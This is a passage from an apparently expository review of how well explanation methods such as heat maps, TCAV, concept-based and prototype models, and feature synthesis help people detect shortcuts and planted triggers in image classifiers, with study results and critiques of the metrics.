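The model $f_{\text{spu}}$ relies on the signal, and $f_{\text{norm}}$ is a normal model. Either can receive an image that contains the signal, $x_{\text{spu}}$, or a clean image, $x_{\text{norm}}$. $E_f(x)$ is the explanation of model $f$'s output on image $x$, and $g$ is the ideal explanation, which marks only the signal. The score $S$ measures how similar two explanations are.

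- **K-SSD** (known spurious signal detection) is $S\big(E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, g\big)$. It is high if the explanation marks the shortcut when the shortcut is in the image.
- **CCM** (cause for concern) is $S\big(E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{norm}}),\, E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{norm}})\big)$. It compares the two models on clean images, which are all that a person has who doesn't know the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the flawed model then looks like a sound one.
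- **FAM** (false alarm) is $S\big(E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{spu}})\big)$. It compares the two models on images that contain the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the sound model then looks like a flawed one.

A variant called FAM-GT, $S\big(E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, g\big)$, compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one. The score is high if the explanation marks the signal even though the model doesn't rely on it.

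For heat maps, $S$ is the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two pictures look. It compares small windows at the same position in both pictures. For windows $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is the score for the whole picture, and identical pictures score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. In their own checks, pairs of random images scored below 0.00023 and natural images below 0.005.

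These are their results for the hand radiographs. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each step back through the network.

| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| K-SSD | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CCM | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
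| CCM | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| FAM | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| FAM-GT | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The K-SSD values for the tag are fairly good, so the maps mark a visible shortcut when it is in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM values that when the shortcut is absent, the maps give no sign that the model relies on it.

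That conclusion doesn't follow easily from the numbers. On the researchers' own scale, a CCM of 0.35 to 0.39 means weak similarity, so three of the four methods produce rather different maps for the flawed and sound models, even on clean images. Only Guided Backprop produces much the same maps for both. If the maps of two normal models also score about 0.37, the differences come from the random starting points of training, not from the tag. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, so they could have compared normal models with each other, but they don't report doing so.

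The conclusion may still be right for the simpler reason that the engineer never sees the normal model's map. A flawed model's map of a clean hand image can differ a lot from a normal model's and still look ordinary on its own.

### The right image and the right class

A person can find the tag with a heat map only by looking at a radiograph that contains the tag and requesting the map for the class the tag predicts, which is pre-puberty in the hand experiments. A map for the "late puberty" score explains a different output.

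Tests of other methods have the same requirement. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* includes an experiment with photographs of dogs, ships and cars, in which the researchers planted a patch in the training data. They then pasted the patch onto test images of ships and applied their method to those images. The method located the patch, and did so better when the patch was more common in training, but the researchers chose those test images because they already knew about the patch.

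How much this matters depends on where the engineer gets her images. If they come from the same collection as the training data, all the pre-puberty radiographs will have tags, and she will look at some of them even if she suspects nothing. The map probably does mark the tag then, but she still has to notice it and realise that it is a fault. CCM describes a harder situation, such as checking the model on images from another hospital.

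Influential training images have the same requirement, and the measure used to judge their ranking can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. A model that has learned what young hands look like should have a high share, but the researchers found that the share rises when the model relies on the tag. Every tagged training image is a pre-puberty image. To use invented counts, seven of a normal model's ten top-ranked images for one tagged radiograph might be pre-puberty, while for the flawed model all ten might be, because they all have the tag. The measure therefore improves as the model gets worse, and the researchers warn that it can give "illusory confidence".

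The image usually must contain the shortcut. But a clean image from the shortcut's class can also be informative if the model gets it wrong because the shortcut is missing, as with the sheep that a network mistook for a cow.

### TCAV scores only what someone supplies

This limit of TCAV would matter less if a shortcut also changed the scores of ordinary concepts. For example, if a network predicts age from a tag, it might depend less on the wrist, and a radiologist might find that odd.

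Adebayo and colleagues tested for this using six ordinary concepts for the hand, each a region that radiologists check: three rows of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist annotated 325 images per concept, and the team trained the linear classifier behind each concept 100 times. They compared the resulting scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and computes how often a gap that large would arise by chance.

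Testing the tag or the stripes as a concept showed a significant difference. The ordinary concepts alone showed no significant difference for any of the three signals. That doesn't prove the scores are the same, and the paper doesn't give the size of the gaps, but there was no strong warning sign.

One likely reason is that TCAV counts only the direction of each image's response, not its size. A network that relies mainly on the tag may still respond slightly to the wrist, in the same direction as before. Its wrist score would then stay the same even if the wrist almost never determines the answer.

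Supplying the right concept is not always enough either. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that the linear classifiers used to make concept vectors often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept. The engineer therefore couldn't conclude from high accuracy that her vector represents only the tag.

### A blur gives a heat map little to mark

For the blurred background, K-SSD falls to between 0.13 and 0.21. Adding the blur changes most of these networks' predictions, so they rely on it, but their maps hardly resemble the ideal one. Guided Backprop, which did best on the tag, did worst on the blur.

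Adebayo and colleagues don't test why, but a plausible reason is that gradient-based maps tend to be strongest at edges and fine details. They may therefore show a tag, which is full of edges, more clearly than blurring, which removes them. The network responds to the lack of detail over a wide area, so no single pixel contributes much.

The similarity index may exaggerate the drop. Two blank windows score 1, which raises the score of a mostly blank heat map when the ideal map is also mostly blank, as it is for a small tag. The ideal map for the blur covers the whole background, so matching blank windows raise a sparse map's score much less. This is probably not the full explanation, because in the 2020 study with dogs and birds, most heat maps came much closer to an ideal map that also covered the whole background.

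The paper's figures for the blur are also inconsistent. Another table in its appendix seems to report the same comparison under a different name, but gives 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92, which would mean that the maps mark the blur well. The low figures match the paper's text and its TCAV results, which showed no significant difference for the blur even when the researchers supplied it as a concept.

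A better map would solve only part of the problem because, as with the overlapping features in *Two4Two*, the location doesn't identify the feature.

### Heat maps mark a tag that the model ignores

Maps can also highlight a shortcut that a model barely uses. For the tag, normal models had FAM-GT values between 0.46 and 0.61, so their maps moderately resemble a map that marks only the tag, even though adding a tag changes fewer than one in ten of their predictions. In the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models matched that tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than those of models that relied on the tag (0.71).

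Agreement between blank areas inflates these numbers too, so the gap between K-SSD and FAM-GT is more informative than either value alone. For the hands, the gap is 0.09 for the gradient map, 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for Guided Backprop. The maps do mark the tag more clearly when the model relies on it, but a person who sees one map has to judge whether the tag is bright enough to matter without a threshold to compare it to.

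Guided Backprop shows how a method can do well on one measure for the wrong reason. It has the highest K-SSD for the tag, but also the highest CCM, FAM and FAM-GT. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that such maps barely change when the network's later layers change. If a map depends mostly on the image and the early layers, it will mark a conspicuous tag for almost any model. An engineer who used only Guided Backprop would often find the tag, but would also often conclude that a sound model relies on it.

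The researchers conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, but their evidence is hard to interpret. They report no significant difference in FAM between normal and spurious models, although FAM as they define it should differ between the two if the method works well.

### Does it help to discover the concepts automatically?

TCAV requires somebody to think of the tag first, a problem that software that discovers concepts might solve. Adebayo and colleagues call this approach promising and tested the first step of one such method, ACE. That step cuts images into segments, and a signal can become a concept only if the segmentation separates it from the rest of the image. When they ran the segmentation on images with planted signals, the tag came out as its own segment in 25% of the images. They describe segmentation as ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

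ACE might still reveal the tag, because it doesn't need to isolate the tag in every image. About ten out of 40 tagged radiographs would yield a tag segment. These segments would look almost identical, so they could well form a group, and the engineer would then see a row of hospital tags with a score next to it. The researchers didn't run the later steps, so it is unclear whether this would happen.

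Methods that group image segments have nothing to group for the stripes and the blur. A blurred background might come out as a segment, but the blur would be mixed with everything else about the background. Newer methods such as CRAFT avoid segmentation by using regular crops. Even with these methods, people don't have to name a shortcut such as the tag, but the images still have to contain it.

### Do the explanations contain a signal that nobody sees?

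*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* is a direct reply to the 2022 study. It replaces the human viewer with a classifier trained to predict from a single explanation whether the model behind it is spurious or clean. If the classifier does better than chance on models it wasn't trained on, the explanations must contain some trace of the shortcut.

The idea comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier, the average error measured in bits would be

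$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the explanations from the two kinds of model are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of perfect for this to work, so the researchers use plain accuracy as the score, with 50% meaning that the classifier found nothing.

They worked with two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted one of three shortcuts in one class: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or faint noise over the whole image. For each shortcut, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models. Explanations from 70 of each served to train the classifier, and explanations from the other 30 of each to test it. These are the accuracies:

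| Dataset | Shortcut | Integrated Gradients | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of these are above 50%, including those for the noise, which has no location. Concept explanations did worst in five of the six rows. The researchers note that a concept explanation is only a short list of predictions, so it has less room for traces than a whole heat map.

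The classifier could still identify the model from a heat map of a clean image whose class had nothing to do with the shortcut. It was right at least 98.4% of the time on 3dshapes and between 59.0% and 68.9% of the time on dSprites. The researchers looked at the 3dshapes maps and saw nothing that a person could use. They suggest that learning a shortcut can change how a network processes images in unrelated classes.

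The paper also casts doubt on the SSIM figures. As a test, the researchers invented three kinds of heat map: ideal, noisy, and pure noise. The pure noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD, barely below the ideal map's 1.000, but only 51.2% on the researchers' own measure, which is close to guessing.

This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found almost no similarity between random images. The constants in the SSIM formula could explain the difference. With $c_2 = 0.0009$, a common choice, two unrelated windows with equal brightness and zero covariance score $0.0009 / 0.0209 = 0.04$ if each has a variance of 0.01. If the maps are much fainter and the variance is 0.00001, the windows score $0.0009 / 0.00092 = 0.98$. Two unrelated noise maps can therefore score as completely different or nearly identical, depending on how the researchers scale them. Labels such as "weak" and "moderate" don't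 carry over from one study to another, though comparisons within one set-up, such as tag against blur, are safer.

### What if you have only one model?

The reply shows that explanations contain more information than people get from them, so missing information doesn't explain all the failures in the 2022 study. But the engineer may still be unable to use the extra information.

The classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* learned from explanations of 140 models, with the right answer for each, and all the spurious ones had the same shortcut as the spurious models in the test. The paper describes the shortcut as unknown, and nobody tells the classifier where to look, but the engineer has only one model and no right answers to learn from. She could build a similar collection by training models with and without the tag, but only if she already knew about the tag. The main experiments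 also don't test whether a classifier trained on the square would recognise a model that relies on the stripe, which would be much closer to her problem.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the heat maps of the model under inspection with those of two reference models. One learned the same task from data in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced across the labels, and the other learned to predict the attribute itself. If the inspected model's map agrees with the attribute model's map after subtracting what the balanced model explains, the inspected model probably relies on the shortcut. The result is a usable picture of how the models differ, but this method also requires someone to name the attribute before the data can be balanced.

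### Searching a single model for an unnamed shortcut

Some methods need neither a second model nor a name for the shortcut, and researchers have tested three of them on shortcuts they had planted or already knew about.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from 2019, sorts the heat maps of a whole dataset into groups of similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested it on nine versions of five datasets, most with only about ten images in each rare group. SpRAy gave usable groups for five of the nine. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was how opaque a watermark was, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. It gave no usable groups when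 the shortcut was the gender of a face.

Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the planted shortcut, such as a black bar across a few tissue slides or the background colour behind a face. The black bar appeared in only one class, so it may have been a real shortcut that nobody had planted, but the answer key didn't include it. Even the good results took a lot of tuning, and the researchers doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced them.

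Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search the model's mistakes instead. They extract ten concepts for each class from crops of images, in the same way as CRAFT. For each misclassified image, they compute a small change to the activations that would correct the answer, and record which concepts this change switches on or off. If the network called a waterbird on land a landbird, the correction tends to add the concept "sea". If it called a landbird on water a waterbird, the correction tends to remove it. A concept's score is the average of how consistently it appears in the first case and disappears in the second. If "sea" appears in 70% of the missed waterbirds and disappears in 60% of the false ones, it scores 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.55 that the researchers use. (The percentages are invented.)

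On *Waterbirds*, the method consistently found concepts that were mostly background. An automatic labelling tool described them in words an engineer could understand at once, such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts did not help.

The method did less well on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. The flagged concepts were only slightly more correlated with gender (0.163) than the others (0.124), and the labels were mostly about hair. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender is spread over many parts of a face, so no single type of crop captures it.

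Their method also needs enough mistakes to learn from. In a test set from the same collection as the tagged hand radiographs, the link between tag and class would have no exceptions, so the tag would cause hardly any mistakes.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that can make its own exceptions. The agent guesses which feature a model relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and starts again if the model's scores don't fit. It doesn't need an existing image of the shortcut, provided that the image generator can draw it.

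Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with a built-in dependence, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the image has no beach. Another ten models each depended on two features. When a model needed both features, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only 20%, and a version that didn't check its own conclusions never found both. Li and colleagues think the agent stops looking once it has found one explanation that works. The agent ran on a language model from 2024, so a current one would probably do better.

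## Does a model built from readable concepts make shortcuts easier to find?

Heat maps and TCAV scores describe networks that were not designed to be readable. A model built from readable concepts computes its answer from a list of concepts that a person can inspect. If the model relies on a shortcut, the shortcut should be on the list, and the person can remove it.

Four studies have tested whether models built from readable concepts make shortcuts easier to find, or a closely related question. People worked quickly and often removed concepts that were harming the model, but removing a concept sometimes made the model worse. None of the studies compared these people with others who were given heat maps or plain examples.

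### A shortcut as an item on a list

To train the original kind of concept bottleneck model, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), somebody has to label the training images with every concept.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of that work by converting a network that already exists. They keep everything except its final layer and represent each concept $i$ as a direction $c_i$ in the activations $f(x)$. The direction can come from example images, as in TCAV, or from a word, using CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into the same space. The image's score for the concept is

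$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

A new final layer adds up these scores, with a weight $w_i$ for each concept and a constant $b$:

$$\text{class score} = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x) + b$$

Training drives many of the weights to zero, which keeps the list of concepts short. If the model recognises tables by the dogs next to them, "dog" should have a large weight for the class "table". Removing "dog" from the list means setting that weight to zero.

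The engineer could convert her knee network this way, but the list would describe the converted model. The hospital is about to use the original, which may rely on the tag more or less than the converted one.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, explain how a prototype model gets its list. The network turns each region of an image into a list of numbers $q$, and each prototype $p$ is a list of the same length. The prototype's activation on a region is

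$$\text{act}(p, q) = \log \frac{\lVert p - q \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert p - q \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

which is large when the two are close. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a region at distance 1 scores 0.7. The model takes each prototype's highest activation anywhere in the image and adds these up with weights. During training, the procedure regularly replaces each prototype with the closest region of a real training image, so people can look at it as a piece of a photograph.

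Bontempelli and colleagues give an example in which every training picture of the crested auklet, a seabird, has a blue square on it. The square becomes one of the model's prototypes for auklets, so the model fails to recognise auklets without a square and mistakes other birds with a square for auklets. A person who sees a blue square in a list of bird parts should know at once that something is wrong.

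A model built from a list of named concepts can show a shortcut only if the list has a word for it. A prototype model learns its own concepts, but each one is an image patch, so a tint over the whole picture would be hard to recognise. The hospital tag should be easier because it can fit within a patch. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* reports that unwanted text in an X-ray is easy to identify with PIP-Net, a prototype model, and that people can switch off unwanted prototypes by hand.

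### Does a shorter list help?

An ordinary network also has a list of sorts, since its final layer adds up weighted features, but the list is far too long to read. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested whether shortening it helps people. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual final layer uses all 2,048 features for every class. They fitted a new one that, in their main test with people, used about 39 per class.

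Crowdworkers saw five features for a class whose name they didn't know. Each feature was shown as a computer-generated picture that strongly activates it, with its weight underneath. The workers chose which of three photographs the model would most strongly assign to the class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the short list and 35.6% with the full one; guessing would give 33.3%.

Five features can account for a good part of a decision when a model uses a short list of 39, but usually not when it uses the full list of 2,048. On a standard network, Wong and colleagues kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each class. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.8% for the model with the short list, and from 74.0% to 58.5% for the model with the full list. Someone who reads only the top of a long list can therefore get a misleading picture of the model.

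Another of their tests is closer to a search for shortcuts. Workers saw six photographs, three from each of two classes, that strongly activated the same feature. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and judged whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. With the short list, they found a shared pattern in 20% more cases but judged a smaller share of the patterns to be spurious.

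The workers described patterns such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers added fences and water to pictures of other things, the model's answer changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", which confirms that it uses those patterns. But nobody had planted these patterns, so the study can't show how many other shortcuts the workers missed.

The workers could also recognise the cause of individual mistakes. Wong and colleagues picked photographs that the model got wrong because of a single feature, and asked workers whether a picture of that feature matched the photograph. Workers said it did in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. They didn't know the right label or the model's answer, so they could not have based their judgement on the mistake.

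### Which words don't belong?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked people to edit the list. They built nine tasks from *MetaShift* photographs. Each task had five classes, one with a planted shortcut. In one task, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but none of the test pictures of keyboards did.

Thirty volunteers who worked in machine learning took part. For each task, they saw the ten words with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed any they thought might stop the model from working in the real world. The instructions suggested removing words that seemed completely unrelated to the class. Nobody told them what the shortcut was. On average, they removed 3.65 words and spent 34 seconds per task.

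The researchers compared these edits with removing the same number of words at random. They also tried two methods that need pictures from the test setting: greedy removal, which repeatedly picks the word whose removal helps most, and further training on such pictures. These are the accuracies on the affected class:

| | All nine tasks | Keyboards with cats | Televisions with fireplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
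| No edit | 62.0% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| Random removal | 60.4% | 41.2% | 42.8% |
| Removal by people | 71.9% | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Greedy removal | 74.0% | 79.9% | 48.3% |
| Further training | 82.4% | 98.0% | 88.0% |

People did nearly as well as the greedy method, although they had no test pictures. All 30 improved the model on average across the tasks, but only eight improved it in every task.

In the television task, the list had no good item to remove, so even the greedy method gained only 6.3 points, while further training gained 46. The vocabulary came from a database of words related to the five classes (bus, television, cat, computer and snowboard), so it probably had no good word for a fireplace. The keyboard task may also have lacked the word "cat", but "bird" was one of its classes, so words about animals could have taken its place.

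Random removal is also a weak comparison, because it removes useful words as well as harmful ones. The volunteers looked only at words, and removing the odd ones from a list about keyboards takes common sense more than insight into the model. Making this task easy is an advantage of readable models, but a person would probably keep a shortcut whose name sounds relevant. The researchers measured accuracy, so we also don't know how often people removed a word for the planted shortcut itself.

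### Bird or background?

A later version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* tests the same idea with pictures. The researchers chose five bird species for which the background had a large effect on the model, rather than planting a shortcut. They trained a prototype model with two prototypes per species.

In each round, ten people recruited online looked at highlighted patches and decided whether each one covered part of the bird or only background. If at least 80% of them answered "background", the researchers added a penalty to the training objective that is high when any of the species' prototypes still responds to that patch. They then retrained the model and showed its new prototypes to ten new people.

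Participants judged each image in six seconds and agreed with each other 96% of the time because the question was easy. It already named the background as the suspected shortcut, so they only had to recognise it.

Removing one shortcut sometimes led to another. After the first correction, the model stopped using most of the tree branches and sky that people had rejected, but a prototype for one species now showed the sea. After two rounds of corrections, no one had any remaining objections. The corrected model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the uncorrected model.

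The researchers also tried the method on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, where F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. They did the judging in their own laboratory this time, so the result doesn't show that a doctor or an engineer would have noticed the same problems.

### Do people agree on what to strike out?

Enouen and Galhotra used both kinds of readable model in one study. For both *Waterbirds* and *MetaShift*, six computer science graduate students each looked for spurious concepts in PIP-Net and in Post-hoc CBM, the converted kind of network that Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced.

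PIP-Net had roughly 100 to 200 concepts. For each one, students saw the ten image patches that activated it most, and could open three full pictures with the patch marked. Post-hoc CBM had roughly 10 to 30 concepts, which students saw as words. There were three versions of each model, trained from different random starting points, and two students checked each version. This is how often the two agreed:

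| | *Waterbirds* | *MetaShift* |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net (patches) | 97.9% | 82.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM (words) | 51.4% | 44.8% |

A concept given as a word can be ambiguous, whereas a patch of bamboo is plainly not part of a bird. In one *MetaShift* model, the five main concepts for cats included "bookcase" and "mouse". A bookcase is clearly part of the room, but "mouse" could mean the animal or a computer mouse.

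The words may also poorly describe what the model responds to. The same five concepts included both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers", so each probably responds to whiskers of any length. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* raises this problem for concept bottleneck models in general, because people can't check whether a concept means what they think it means. To solve it, the paper ties each concept to visible parts of images.

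However, the gap between patches and words may be smaller than it looks, because Enouen and Galhotra don't explain how they calculated agreement. They may have counted every concept on which both students made the same choice. In that case, if two students each struck out ten of 150 concepts, with none in common, they would still agree on the other 130, or 87%. If they each struck out ten of 20 words at random, they would agree on about half. If agreement instead means the overlap between the concepts the students struck out, the gap is real and large.

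Agreement also doesn't show that the students were right. Enouen and Galhotra report how many concepts the students removed, but not how many of these were about the background, so we can't count hits and false alarms to compare with those in the *Two4Two* study.

The students also had a lot of help. In the instructions, the researchers told them that the models had learned shortcuts, gave the familiar example of wolves and snow, and said they had added some possibly spurious words to the list for Post-hoc CBM. They had added useful words too, because without bird features a student might have struck out everything.

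### Why can striking out a shortcut make a model worse?

Enouen and Galhotra measured success by worst-group accuracy, on the grounds that a model without the shortcut should do better on birds and pets in unusual settings. These are the averages:

| | PIP-Net, *Waterbirds* | PIP-Net, *MetaShift* | Post-hoc CBM, *Waterbirds* | Post-hoc CBM, *MetaShift* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
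| After removal | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and the full method | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal helped PIP-Net slightly and hurt Post-hoc CBM badly. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model calls a bird a waterbird whenever this score is positive:

$$3 \times \text{sea} + 1 \times \text{beak} - 1$$

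A waterbird at sea, with a sea score of 1 and a beak score of 0.8, gets 2.8, so the model correctly calls it a waterbird. When a student removes "sea", the same bird gets $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, and the model calls it a landbird. The student was right that "sea" was a shortcut, but the model had never learned to give the beak enough weight to classify the bird correctly without it.

In an experiment without participants, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance by scaling up the remaining positive weights to restore their original total. In the example, the weight of "beak" would rise from 1 to 4. The waterbird would get $3.2 - 1 = 2.2$ and be classified correctly again. A landbird over water with a beak score of 0.1 would get $-0.6$, also correct. In ten tasks where the researchers knew the shortcut and removed it themselves, removal alone raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%,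 while removal with rescaling raised it to 75.0%.

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM's performance dropped more because it has so few concepts. If a model has only 20 concepts and a student removes several it depends on, the model has little left to use. PIP-Net has many more concepts it can use instead.

The remaining concepts can also contain some of the removed information. If most gulls in the training pictures are at sea, the concept "gull-like body" may respond partly to the water. Increasing its weight would then bring back some of the shortcut.

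On *MetaShift*, Post-hoc CBM already did well on its worst group, so it had little to repair, but it lost 10.6 points after the students' removals. False alarms can therefore lead people to damage a fairly sound model.

Readable models have another weakness when their concepts aren't enough for the task. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues converted a network, its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Adding a second path from the raw activations to the answer raised it to 68.0%. But the model can also use a shortcut through that path, where nobody can remove it. In the ten tasks with a known shortcut, these hybrid models reached 71.3% after removal and rescaling, compared with 75.0% for models without the second path.

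### How the students' choices became a repair

Retraining on the original pictures doesn't remove the shortcut, because the pictures still contain it. One *Waterbirds* model originally had "forest" and "tree" among its five main concepts for landbirds. After the students removed background concepts from it, ordinary retraining put "bamboo" among the five. Enouen and Galhotra therefore used the students' choices to change the training data in three steps.

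1. **Label.** They run the model on every training image and record how strongly each struck-out concept is active. This gives them an estimate of which pictures show water or forest, without anyone labelling the pictures.
2. **Reweight.** They make a copy of these records in which the class labels are shuffled, so that background and bird no longer go together. A small classifier learns to tell the shuffled records from the real ones. If it gives a record the probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, the image gets the weight $\eta / (1 - \eta)$. Unusual combinations look shuffled, so they count for more.
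3. **Augment.** They add struck-out concepts to images that have low weights, for instance by putting a piece of bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water. The label stays the same, so the model learns that bamboo doesn't make a landbird.

A picture of a waterbird on land might get $\eta = 0.875$, which gives it a weight of 7. In one *Waterbirds* run, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water, so the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land counted as much as about 400 pictures with a weight of 1.

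After this, the five main concepts for landbirds in the same model all described the bird, such as "olive crown" and "hawk-like body". Post-hoc CBM improved to 51.9% on *Waterbirds*, a large but uncertain gain, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. Reweighting without the third step reached 55.6%, so it is unclear whether the added images helped that model. They seem to have helped PIP-Net, which reached only 74.2% on *Waterbirds* from reweighting alone.

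The forgetting penalty that had worked for the five bird species left PIP-Net about where it started, at 71.6% on *Waterbirds* and 52.4% on *MetaShift*. This may be because Bontempelli and colleagues corrected the model again each time a new shortcut appeared, while the students seem to have examined each model only once.

Accuracy after retraining is therefore a poor measure of whether people found the shortcut, because the same struck-out concepts can give 13.9% or 51.9%, depending on what the researchers do next. A high score also doesn't prove that the students contributed much. Enouen and Galhotra tried Learning from Failure, a training method that uses no human feedback and gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased model does poorly on. PIP-Net reached 75.4% on *Waterbirds* and 56.0% on *MetaShift* with this method, compared with 79.4% and 57.3% with the students' choices.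 These differences are smaller than the standard deviations across sessions.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also describes flaws in prototype models as easy for users to identify but harder to fix, because retraining is slow and may not remove them. Its tool finds many prototype models that fit the training data about equally well, so a person who rejects a prototype can immediately switch to a model without it. The researchers demonstrated the tool on a bird classifier with a planted bias and on a skin cancer classifier.

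## Can people identify a planted trigger that their data does not contain?

Suppose the engineer has only radiographs from her own hospital, which doesn't use tags. Heat maps, sorted grids and discovered concepts made from those images can't show her the tag, and TCAV can't score it unless she thinks of it herself.

Most explanation tools analyse a model on a particular dataset, so they can only show how it treats features that the dataset contains. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this partly explains why the tools have uncovered so few unknown faults. They therefore tested tools that generate features that the dataset lacks.

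### Generating the feature

Feature synthesis creates images that strongly drive a chosen output. In its simplest form, it starts with a picture of random noise $x$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score $s_k$ of class $k$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x s_k(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The simplest heat map displays the gradient $\nabla_x s_k(x)$ for one real picture. Feature synthesis follows this gradient for many steps to produce a new picture.

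A concept explanation starts with a property, such as stripes, and measures how much the output depends on it. Feature synthesis starts with the output and produces a picture, and the viewer has to work out which property the picture shows. That can be hard, because following the gradient freely tends to produce patterns that drive the network but look like noise to people. Each method therefore restricts what the picture can look like. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own, which fall into five groups:

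- **TABOR** looks for a small region that changes the network's answer, and penalises large or messy ones.
- **Feature visualisation** generates a whole image that activates one neuron as strongly as possible. The researchers applied it to the output neuron of the class and, separately, to ten neurons inside the network that strongly affect that output. For each, they tried two ways of building the image: from waves (Fourier), and with a small drawing network (CPPN).
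- **Adversarial patches** are small pictures that change the answer when someone pastes them onto other images. The method optimises the patch over many images and positions, so that it works almost anywhere.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries** are also patches, but an image generator draws them, which makes them look more like real things. In the original version, the method adjusts the generator's internal activations. In the researchers' new version, it retrains the generator, which can then produce many different patches.
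- **SNAFUE**, their other new method, starts from such generated patches and searches a large collection of natural pictures for those that the network represents most similarly. It keeps the ones that best change the answer.

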